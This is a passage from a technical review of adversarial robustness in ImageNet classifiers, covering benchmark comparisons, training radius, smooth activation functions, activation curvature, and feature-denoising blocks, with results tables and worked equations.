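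Under the per-pixel limit, the new stem clearly helps the transformer, but ConvNeXt's gain is too small to establish a ranking with AutoAttack: 0.9 points for ConvNeXt-T, and 0.1 or less for the two larger ConvNeXts after 50 epochs. ConvNeXt-T gains much more on the unfamiliar attacks. The networks with new stems had another 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training began, which could explain part of the gain in the table. It cannot explain all of it, because the convolutional stem still added 2.6 points at 4/255 for ViT-S and 11 points under the ℓ₂ attack for ConvNeXt-T when the networks started from random weights without that extra training.

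### The ARES benchmark

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 ImageNet networks in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, and the training methods included ordinary training, pre-training on ImageNet-21K, self-supervised learning (which needs no labels) and adversarial training. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images. They adversarially trained their own networks with three PGD steps at 4/255, using 300 epochs for the transformers and ConvNeXts.

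| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin is a transformer that, like a convolutional network, works at progressively coarser resolutions. ConvNeXt performs similarly without the transformer's attention mechanism, which suggests that attention is not decisive. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead credit features that the two designs share, such as larger windows and fewer activation layers. The gap between these two models and the ResNets is weaker evidence about design, because the ResNets were trained for only 95 epochs and with a different optimiser.

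Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured the effect of individual parts of their recipe on a smaller Swin-S, which had 48.7% robust accuracy without any of them. RandAugment added 1.0 point, Mixup 5.2, label smoothing 0.5 and weight averaging 0.2. With only 1,000 test images, only the Mixup gain is large enough to be confident about. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many recipes include, lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Singh and colleagues found mild weight decay harmless, but a setting ten times their default lowered a ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5%.

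The benchmark's main output is a set of robustness curves. For each image, a binary search looks for the breaking radius, which is the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. For example, if the attack succeeds at 4/255, the search can try 2/255, and if the attack fails there, 3/255.

Some of the normally trained networks with the highest clean accuracy lost accuracy fastest as the attack radius grew. The accuracy curves of the adversarially trained networks ran nearly parallel, so their ranking at 4/255 mostly held at other radii, but nearly all of them had trained at the same radius. One that had trained at a larger radius, a ResNet-152 with denoising blocks, scored below the standard adversarially trained ResNet-152 at 4/255 and above it at 8/255.

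### Where the leaderboard stands

Records from a few years ago have since been far exceeded. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a new best robust accuracy of 38.61% with a Swin-B trained for 10 epochs. In the same month, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* described a ViT-B trained from scratch with two PGD steps, which Singh and colleagues list at 53.5%. They reached 56.3% with a ConvNeXt-B in 2023.

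Much of this progress came without any change in architecture. The next table gives four results for Swin-B at 4/255. The second is from *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust networks. The last is for MIMIR, a network that Xu and others released in 2024.

| Who trained the Swin-B | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
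| *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 75.3% | 38.8% | ARES, 1,000 |
| Mao and colleagues | 75.1% | 47.4% | RobustBench, 5,000 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | 76.6% | 57.3% | ARES, 1,000 |
| Xu and others (MIMIR) | 77.6% | 57.7% | ARES, 1,000 |

The training procedure changed the score by nearly 19 points. Liu, Dong and colleagues gained five points by moving from Swin-B to Swin-L, which has more than twice as many parameters. A team that improves its training procedure while also changing its activation function or adding a filter can therefore easily attribute the gain to the wrong change.

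The first and last rows come from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. In this November 2026 study they measured 17 RobustBench networks on the same 1,000 images as the ARES benchmark, and confirmed the ARES figures for four more, including Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The leaders on this common sample are close together:

- Swin-L from ARES, 62.3%
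- Swin-L from MIMIR, 61.4%
- ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, from Singh and colleagues, 60.5%
- ConvNeXt-L from ARES, 60.1%

The first two are too close to rank. The sample also seems slightly easy. Four older networks, one by Salman and others and three by Debenedetti and others, scored 1.3 to 2.0 points higher on it than on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. The ARES Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B also scored about one point higher on it.

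In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 30 networks on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard in July 2026. The top entry, MeanSparse by Amini and others, had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. It modifies the trained ARES Swin-L by suppressing small deviations of the network's internal features from their average values. The unmodified Swin-L's 62.3% robust accuracy looks higher only because it was measured on different images. MeanSparse's score deserves some caution because Yao and colleagues, who searched for attacks, found AutoAttack reliable on networks that rely on adversarial training alone, but much less so on some defences with added components.

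The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard's top score is a lower bound on the best achieved by late 2026. None of the 21 networks that Reznik and colleagues examined has more than about 200 million parameters. Their results don't show how robust a much larger vision transformer could be, although larger versions of the same design were more robust in both the ARES results and those of Singh and colleagues.

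### Why a network trained at one radius loses at others

The best two-step ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues trained at 4/255 only. They tested it at five radii, counting zero:

| Radius | 0 (clean) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

The drop between neighbouring columns grows from 9.0 points to 13.4. Beyond 4/255, the network is tested on images that its training never included, and the min-max objective penalises wrong answers only inside that radius. Some robustness carries over because pushing the decision boundary away from an image usually leaves some margin beyond the radius, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

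Training at a larger radius has its own drawback, because it can make a network ignore features that would help it when the attack is weak or absent. As an invented example, suppose a measure of fur texture is +5 for huskies and −5 for malamutes, and an attacker can shift it by 4 units at a radius of 4/255 and by 8 units at 8/255. At 4/255 a husky's texture can fall to +1, which still indicates the right breed, but at 8/255 it can fall to −3, which indicates the wrong one. A network trained at 4/255 can therefore use texture to tell the breeds apart, while one trained at 8/255 must learn to ignore it.

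Real networks behave in a way that fits this account. Liu, Dong and colleagues removed fine detail from images and recorded how much of it each network needed to get the right answer. The average bandwidth required was 28.1 for an ordinary Swin-B and 21.6 for the adversarially trained one, so robust networks rely more on coarse shapes. This compares ordinary with adversarial training, and not one training radius with another. Singh and colleagues' tables give a more direct view of the radius:

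| Network | Clean, trained at 4/255 | Clean, trained at 8/255 | Robust at 8/255, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.9% | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S | 72.3% | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| XCiT-L | 73.8% | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.3% | 71.7% | 33.2% |

Debenedetti and others adversarially trained XCiT, another kind of transformer, from scratch at 8/255. Singh and colleagues instead trained a ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 for 50 epochs, then fine-tuned it at 8/255 for 25 more. The fine-tuned network beats the one in the previous table by 2.8 points at 8/255 but trails it by 4.2 points on clean images, so their robustness curves must cross at a radius between 0 and 8/255. The 2.8-point lead probably understates the benefit of fine-tuning at 8/255, because the fine-tuned network started from a weaker version, with 54.4% accuracy at 4/255 instead of 56.1%.

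The effect of the radius also depends on image size. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side gives the attacker 196,608 values to change instead of 150,528, yet it raised the ConvNeXt-B's accuracy at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%. At 320 pixels, the network still gained 0.5 points at 4/255 but lost 2.5 at 8/255. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same resolution as well as the same radius.

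### How averaging over radii can change the ranking

Because the curves cross, the winner can depend on the scoring rule. In the following invented example, network A was trained at a radius of 4/255 and network B at 8/255.

| Radius | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75% | 70% |
| 2/255 | 66% | 62% |
| 4/255 | 56% | 53% |
| 6/255 | 42% | 45% |
| 8/255 | 28% | 36% |
| **Average of 2, 4, 6 and 8** | **48.0%** | **49.0%** |

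A beats B by three points at 4/255. B is one point ahead on the average of the four attacked radii, because its eight-point lead at 8/255 outweighs its smaller deficits at 2/255 and 4/255. But A has the higher average if 8/255 is excluded (54.7% to 53.3%) or if clean accuracy is included as a fifth score (53.4% to 53.2%).

With many evenly spaced radii, the average has a simple meaning. Let $r_i$ be the breaking radius of image $i$, or zero if the network gets the unaltered image wrong. Then the average height of the curve up to a largest radius $R$ is

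$$\frac{1}{R}\int_0^R \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\min(r_i, R)}{R}$$

This score is the mean breaking radius as a share of $R$, with anything above $R$ counted as $R$. Increasing one image's breaking radius from 6/255 to 8/255 raises the score as much as increasing another's from 0 to 2/255. Neither change affects a score measured only at 4/255. Teams that know the scoring rule in advance can choose their training radius to suit it.

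### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared each robust network's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same or the closest standard design. On ImageNet the robust networks were 8.5 points lower on average, with individual differences ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. They averaged 17.9 points below CoCa, the best ordinary classifier of any kind at 91.0%, but that gap is a poor measure of the effect of adversarial training because CoCa learned from both images and text. The matched comparison is more useful, though its baselines are published figures from teams that used different training recipes.

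The ARES results avoid some of that problem, since Liu, Dong and colleagues tested both versions of each network in the same way:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 |

ViT-B seems to lose little clean accuracy from adversarial training because the ordinary ViT-B it is compared with is weak. An ordinary ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reaches 84.6%, which is 11.2 points above the adversarially trained network.

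Clean and robust accuracy trade off against each other within a given design, but both have risen across the field. The robust networks on RobustBench averaged 62.6% clean accuracy among those published in 2019 and 77.4% among those from 2024. Larger networks in Reznik and colleagues' sample also tended to do better on both measures. A leaderboard where the most robust networks are also among the most accurate therefore doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared.

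Some drawbacks of adversarial training appear only on other kinds of images. It lowered ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, from 27.1% to 17.7%. It raised accuracy on sketches from 40.1% to 45.1%, as one would expect of a network that relies more on shape. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which robust networks disagreed with one another, and asked people to choose between two labels for each. The 17 RobustBench networks matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people's choices more often.

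## Why do smoother activations help adversarial training?

ResNets use an activation function called ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. In one comparison on ImageNet, replacing ReLU with a smooth function, which bends gradually, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 26.4% to 35.5%. The size of the gain depends heavily on the training procedure. Newer designs such as ConvNeXt and Swin already use a smooth function.

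### The functions and their slopes

Four functions cover most of this literature:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x) \qquad \mathrm{softplus}_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 + e^{\alpha x}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,s(x) \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sharpness α controls how tightly softplus bends around ReLU's corner. ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The other slopes, with $\varphi$ for the normal density, are

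$$\mathrm{softplus}_\alpha' = s(\alpha x) \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}' = s(x) + x\,s(x)(1 - s(x)) \qquad \mathrm{GELU}' = \Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x)$$

| Function | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.1 | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| SiLU | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
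| GELU | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

"Smooth" in this work means only that the slope has no jumps. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, and researchers loosely call its largest value the function's curvature.

### Why a jump in slope matters twice

Adversarial training computes two gradients for each image, one to build the attack and one to update the weights. Both contain the slope of every activation they pass through. For a unit with input $z = wh + b$ and output $\sigma(z)$,

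$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma}\,\sigma'(z)\,w \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma}\,\sigma'(z)\,h$$

Suppose that a unit's input is $z = -0.05$, that a larger output from the unit would raise the loss, and that the attacker could push $z$ up to 0.15. ReLU's slope at −0.05 is zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the attacker's gradient. A one-step attack follows that gradient, so it may lower $z$ instead of raising it. Softplus with α = 10 has a slope of 0.38 there, so the gradient reflects that raising $z$ would raise the loss.

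The weight update has the same problem. Under ReLU, an image that gives $z = -0.05$ doesn't change this unit's weights because the slope is 0, while a nearly identical image that gives $z = 0.05$ does change them because the slope is 1. With softplus, the slopes are 0.38 and 0.62, so both images change the weights.

### Changing only the backward pass

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested the two effects separately. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255, then measured accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at the same radius. In their first experiment, every network used ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the output. They changed only the backward pass, which computes the gradients, replacing the slope of ReLU with the slope of softplus at α = 10.

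| Where training used the softplus slope | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients for the attack made the training examples harder, which improved robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Better gradients for the weight update improved both robustness and clean accuracy and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the weight update accounts for more of the gain than the attack does. Using softplus in the forward pass as well brought accuracy under PGD to 38.7%.

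Extra computation did not give ReLU the same benefit. A second attack step added only 0.6 points. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.8.

### Which smooth function, and how large a network?

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU in both the forward and backward passes. Every smooth function they tried raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 points, and SiLU did best, with 42.3% accuracy under PGD and 69.7% on clean images.

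Smooth functions usually differ from ReLU in another way too, because they give non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, the team designed a function that is exactly zero for negative inputs and smooth everywhere:

$$\mathrm{SmoothReLU}(x) = x - \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(\alpha x + 1) \quad \text{for } x \ge 0$$

It reached 40.3%, so most of the gain does not need negative inputs to have any effect.

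A second control used ELU, which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for negative ones. Its slope just below zero is α, so it is smooth only at α = 1, where it scored 41.1%. At α = 2 the slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero, and the score fell to 33.2%, about the same as ReLU's. CELU, a variant whose slope has no jump at any α, never lost more than 0.5 points over the same range.

With SiLU fixed, the team tried larger networks:

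| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| ResNeXt-152, 380-pixel images | 78.2% | 51.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| EfficientNet-L1 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| EfficientNet-L1, better training recipe | 82.2% | 58.6% |

A ResNet-152 with ReLU reached only 39.4%, less than the much smaller ResNet-50 with SiLU. The result in the last row was 11.6 points above the previous record, the 47% of Qin and colleagues. Their network already used softplus, so this gain is better evidence for the effect of network size and training than for the effect of smoothness.

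All of these scores were measured with PGD, and Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on CIFAR-10. The 58.6% is therefore not comparable with the 62% that the best networks now reach under AutoAttack.

### More robust, or only harder to attack?

A change in activation could raise a PGD score by making PGD worse at finding adversarial examples. The activation by Xiao and others that keeps only a layer's largest values did this. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) links that activation's failure to a selection step that has no usable derivative. If smooth activations worked the same way, their advantage should shrink under stronger attacks.

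Bai, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2021) ran that test on ImageNet at 4/255 in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, also using one-step adversarial training. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

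GELU's advantage over ReLU grew from 8.0 points under PGD to 9.1 under AutoAttack, so PGD had overstated the ReLU network's robustness by more than the GELU network's. This makes sense because attacks used to test a network depend on the same slopes as the attack used in training. When Xie and colleagues ran a one-step attack on an ordinary ReLU network, using the softplus slope in the attack cut accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9%. The same change cut accuracy by only 0.7 points on an adversarially trained ReLU network.

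Croce and Hein (2022), a separate team, tested the GELU network for hidden weaknesses in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*. They attacked 1,000 images with APGD on two losses and measured 36.7% robust accuracy. Adding AutoAttack's other components, including Square, left the figure unchanged, though Square is too weak an attack to rule out hidden weaknesses on its own.

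The backward-pass experiment is further evidence against the rival explanation. All four of those networks used plain ReLU when tested, so no smooth function could have interfered with the attack. The 3.9-point gain must come from the learned weights. Together with the AutoAttack scores, this makes a strong case that smooth activations produce more robust networks.

### How much depends on the training procedure

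Not every team can expect the nine-point gain. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists a ReLU ResNet-50 at 34.96% under AutoAttack after standard adversarial training, which uses a multi-step attack. That is almost as high as Bai and colleagues' GELU network and 8.6 points above their ReLU one. The two ReLU networks differ in more than the number of attack steps, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a smooth activation partly makes up for a weak training attack. More steps should help ReLU in particular, because each step recomputes the gradient after some units have switched on or off. However, Xie and colleagues found only a small gain from a second step, which suggests otherwise. An ImageNet comparison under AutoAttack that varied only the activation and the number of steps would settle the question.

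Peng and colleagues also compared activations directly, using a fast form of adversarial training and ten steps of PGD on all 50,000 validation images. At 4/255, ReLU scored 30.6%, GELU 33.1% and SiLU 34.1%. Versions of SiLU with learnable parameters did no better than plain SiLU. When the team added SiLU to a ResNet-50 that already had three other improvements, the gain was similar at each radius:

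| | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SiLU | 60.2% | 49.0% | 36.4% | 16.4% |
| After SiLU | 62.0% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Gain in points | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

They trained each version three times, and the standard deviation of the scores was less than 0.3 points, so the gain is not due to chance. Smoothness therefore raises the whole robustness curve, while a larger training radius raises one end and lowers the other. However, the gains are about a third of those Bai and colleagues found, and Croce and Hein gained only 1.5 points from GELU alone in a short 16-epoch run.

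Results on small images are much less consistent:

- Xie and colleagues found that softplus added 2.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and GELU 0.7, while SiLU, their best function on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU.
- *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the reverse for SiLU, which did best on CIFAR-10. Other smooth functions did not reliably help, and the paper still calls ReLU a good choice.
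- *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in a ResNet-18, and ReLU came out best.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that the benefit depends partly on the training settings. With a basic 100-epoch recipe, ReLU beat the smooth functions in most of their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With 400 epochs and weight averaging on CIFAR-10, SiLU beat ReLU. Smooth functions also needed weight decay turned off for the parameters of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel of features by a learned factor. A team that changes only the activation may therefore see no gain, or even a loss.

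### Smoothness or curvature?

Singla et al. (2021) argue in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that the important property is low curvature and that smoothness is not required. They studied robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD. By the end of training, accuracy was 33 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images with ReLU, compared with 7 points higher with SiLU.

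Their main evidence against smoothness is LeakyReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope $k$ for negative ones. It has a corner at zero, but the jump in slope is only $1 - k$. With $k = 0.5$ the gap fell to 4 points, so reducing the jump prevented most of the overfitting without removing the corner. The ELU experiment on ImageNet fits this view, since raising α to 2 created a jump as large as ReLU's.

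A smaller gap is not the same as a more robust network, however. Singla and colleagues also varied the sharpness of SiLU, using $x\,s(\alpha x)$, whose largest second derivative is α/2:

| Sharpness α | Largest second derivative | Attacked training images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
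| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.5% | 49.3% |

The function with the largest gap had the highest test accuracy. Low curvature narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-100, SiLU ended training 5.5 points ahead of ReLU on attacked test images, but when the team kept each network's best checkpoint instead of its last, both scored about 26%.

Reduced overfitting also does not explain the backward-pass results on ImageNet. A change that works by limiting overfitting should leave the training loss the same or higher. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, using the softplus slope in the weight update lowered the training loss, which suggests that optimisation became easier.

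### The second-derivative study

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (March 2026) proposed that both too little and too much curvature in the activation function reduce robustness. They tested three kinds of function, each with a parameter α that sets its sharpness. The first is softplus. The second, $x\,s(\alpha x)$, is $x$ times the slope of softplus, and the third is $x$ times the slope of the second. Their largest second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α.

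Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole-number α from 1 to 50 and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The three curves differed when plotted against α, but when plotted against the largest second derivative, they nearly coincided up to a value of 15, and all three peaked between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a larger network, for two other training methods and on CIFAR-100. The team trained each network only once, but a trend across so many networks is unlikely to be noise.

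| Activation, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| $x\,s(14x)$ | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

Their explanation for the harm from high curvature involves the loss landscape, meaning how the loss changes as the weights change. In a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, target $y$ and squared loss $L$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's bias is

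$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial b_i^2} = \left(W_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\right)^2 + (f - y)\,W_i\,\sigma''(z_i)$$

where $W_i$ is the unit's output weight. A large $\sigma''$ can make this value large, so that small changes in the weights change the loss abruptly, and earlier work links such sharp landscapes to worse results on new images. Yu and colleagues found the flattest landscapes at curvatures of 4 to 10, but they measured this on networks with ordinary training, so the link to robustness is indirect.

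They argue that low curvature makes the function so nearly straight that the network loses capacity. This is doubtful as stated, because every function in the family is a rescaled copy of its α = 1 version, $\sigma_\alpha(x) = \sigma_1(\alpha x)/\alpha$. A layer can therefore imitate a sharper function by enlarging its inputs and shrinking its outputs, and batch normalisation can learn the enlargement. So sharpness probably affects the starting point and ease of training more than what the network can represent. This would also explain why Huang and colleagues had to exempt batch normalisation from weight decay, since weight decay shrinks the learned factors and keeps inputs in the nearly straight region around zero. ReLU doesn't have this problem, because rescaling leaves its shape unchanged.

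The range of 4 to 10 needs testing on ImageNet before it is used there, because Yu and colleagues used only CIFAR images. Xie and colleagues' ImageNet ranking conflicts with it. Among the standard functions they tried, softplus with α = 10 has the maximum second derivative closest to the recommended range, at 2.5, but it scored lowest of the smooth functions. SiLU, with a maximum of 0.5, scored highest. These were PGD scores after one-step training, so they do not refute the rule, but they give no reason to expect it to hold on ImageNet.

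### What is left when the network already uses GELU

ConvNeXt, Swin and the standard vision transformers use GELU by default, and EfficientNet uses SiLU, so a team that starts from one of them already has the gain from replacing ReLU. Smoothness alone does not explain why these networks do so well. When Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-50 with GELU and a ConvNeXt-T with the same recipe, the ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet-50 reached 36.7%.

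Replacing GELU with SiLU might add a little. The difference was about one point in Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255. A sharper function could add more if the second-derivative result carried over from CIFAR-10, where $x\,s(14x)$ beat GELU by 3.1 points. GELU is very close to $x\,s(1.7x)$, so the change amounts to raising the coefficient from 1.7 to 14. But Yu and colleagues did not test transformers or ConvNeXts, which use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation.

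Switching to a much sharper activation function would also mean repeating some or all of the ordinary training before adversarial training. The best recipes start from a network whose weights were fitted to GELU during ordinary training, and the new function would change the output of every layer.

The number of activation layers may matter as well as their shape. ConvNeXt has one per block while ResNet-50 has three, and Liu, Dong and colleagues count this among the likely reasons for ConvNeXt's robustness. But when Peng and colleagues removed activations from ResNet-50's blocks, average accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 30.6% with all three to 29.0% with two and 24.8% with one.

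## Do denoising filters add robustness, or only appear to?

An adversarial perturbation looks like faint noise, so filtering it out is an obvious defence. A filter can act on the input image or on the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Filtering feature maps added about three points of accuracy to an adversarially trained ImageNet network under attacks with random targets. Under a strong untargeted attack at 4/255, networks trained alike with and without these filters scored about the same. Filtering the image appears to add more robustness than it does, because part of the benefit disappears when the attack takes the filter into account.

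In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues moved the filter from the image to the feature maps. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50's feature maps for clean photographs and for copies attacked with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The maps were active mostly on the object in a clean photograph, but also across the background in the attacked copy. The per-pixel limit does not restrict how much each feature changes, and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. This evidence is only visual. They found no fair way to compare noise levels between networks, because adding a filter and retraining changes the scale of all the features.

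### Non-local means on four feature values

An ordinary blur averages each point with its neighbours. Non-local means averages it with every point in the map, and gives more weight to the points that resemble it:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of channel values at position $i$, $f$ is the weight, and $C$ is a normalising factor. Xie and colleagues tried two weightings:

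$$\text{softmax:}\quad f = e^{\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \quad C = \sum_j f \qquad\qquad \text{dot product:}\quad f = x_i^\top x_j, \quad C = N$$

θ and φ are linear maps that the network learns, $d$ is the number of channels and $N$ the number of positions.

A map with one channel and four positions might have the values 2, 2, 0 and 0.5. The first two positions lie on the object and the others on the background, where the 0.5 is noise. If training has set both θ and φ to $2(x-1)$, each turns the four values into 2, 2, −2 and −1. The softmax weights for the noisy position are then proportional to $e^{-2}$, $e^{-2}$, $e^{2}$ and $e^{1}$, and dividing by their sum gives 0.013, 0.013, 0.712 and 0.262. The new value at that position is 0.013 × 2 + 0.013 × 2 + 0.712 × 0 + 0.262 × 0.5 = 0.18.

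| Position | Value | After softmax filter | After dot-product filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 2.00 | 4.13 |
| Object | 2 | 2.00 | 4.13 |
| Background | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Background, noisy | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.03 |

The softmax filter removes almost two thirds of the noise and leaves the object unchanged, but it depends on the learned maps θ and φ. Without them, the largest values would get the largest weights everywhere, and the filter would raise the noise from 0.5 to 1.49. Xie and colleagues likewise found that the softmax version needs its learned maps, while the dot-product version works without them.

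With a single channel, the dot-product filter only multiplies every value by the same number, here 2.06. It needs several channels to have any filtering effect. Its formula can be rewritten as

$$y_i = M x_i, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top$$

The matrix $M$ strengthens combinations of channels that are common in the image and weakens rare ones. Suppose the four positions have two channels each, with values (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), where the 1 is noise. The filter turns the noisy position into (8.5, 1.25), so the noise falls from 50% to 15% of the first channel's value. The three clean positions become (8, 1), so they gain some noise, as they would in any average.

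### How a denoising block is built

A denoising block applies the filter, passes the result through a 1×1 convolution $W$, and adds it to the block's input:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

A 1×1 convolution applies the same learned linear map, $W$, to the channels at each position. Filtering can remove useful signal along with the noise, so the block adds the input back to preserve the signal. $W$ sets how much the filtered version contributes to the sum. The original noise also stays in the sum, so the block only makes it smaller relative to the signal. With $W = 1$ in the softmax example, the noise falls from 25% of the object's value to 17%.

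The softmax version is nearly the same calculation as self-attention, the core operation of transformers, with θ(x) as the query and φ(x) as the key. Self-attention averages a third learned version of the features, called the values, while the denoising filter averages the features themselves, so each channel keeps its meaning. A vision transformer therefore already has something very close to this filter in every layer, and has less to gain from an added block than a ResNet does.

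### What four blocks added to a ResNet-152

Xie and colleagues adversarially trained plain versions of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, and a ResNet-152 with four softmax denoising blocks, one at the end of each stage. The training attack was PGD with 30 steps at 16/255, aimed at a random wrong class. Training for 110 epochs required 3,410 passes per image, almost three times as many as the longest recipe that Singh and colleagues used. The plain ResNet-152 took 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs.

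They tested on all 50,000 validation images, again with random targets at 16/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network still gave the right class.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, plain | not given | 49.7% | not given |
| ResNet-152, plain | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

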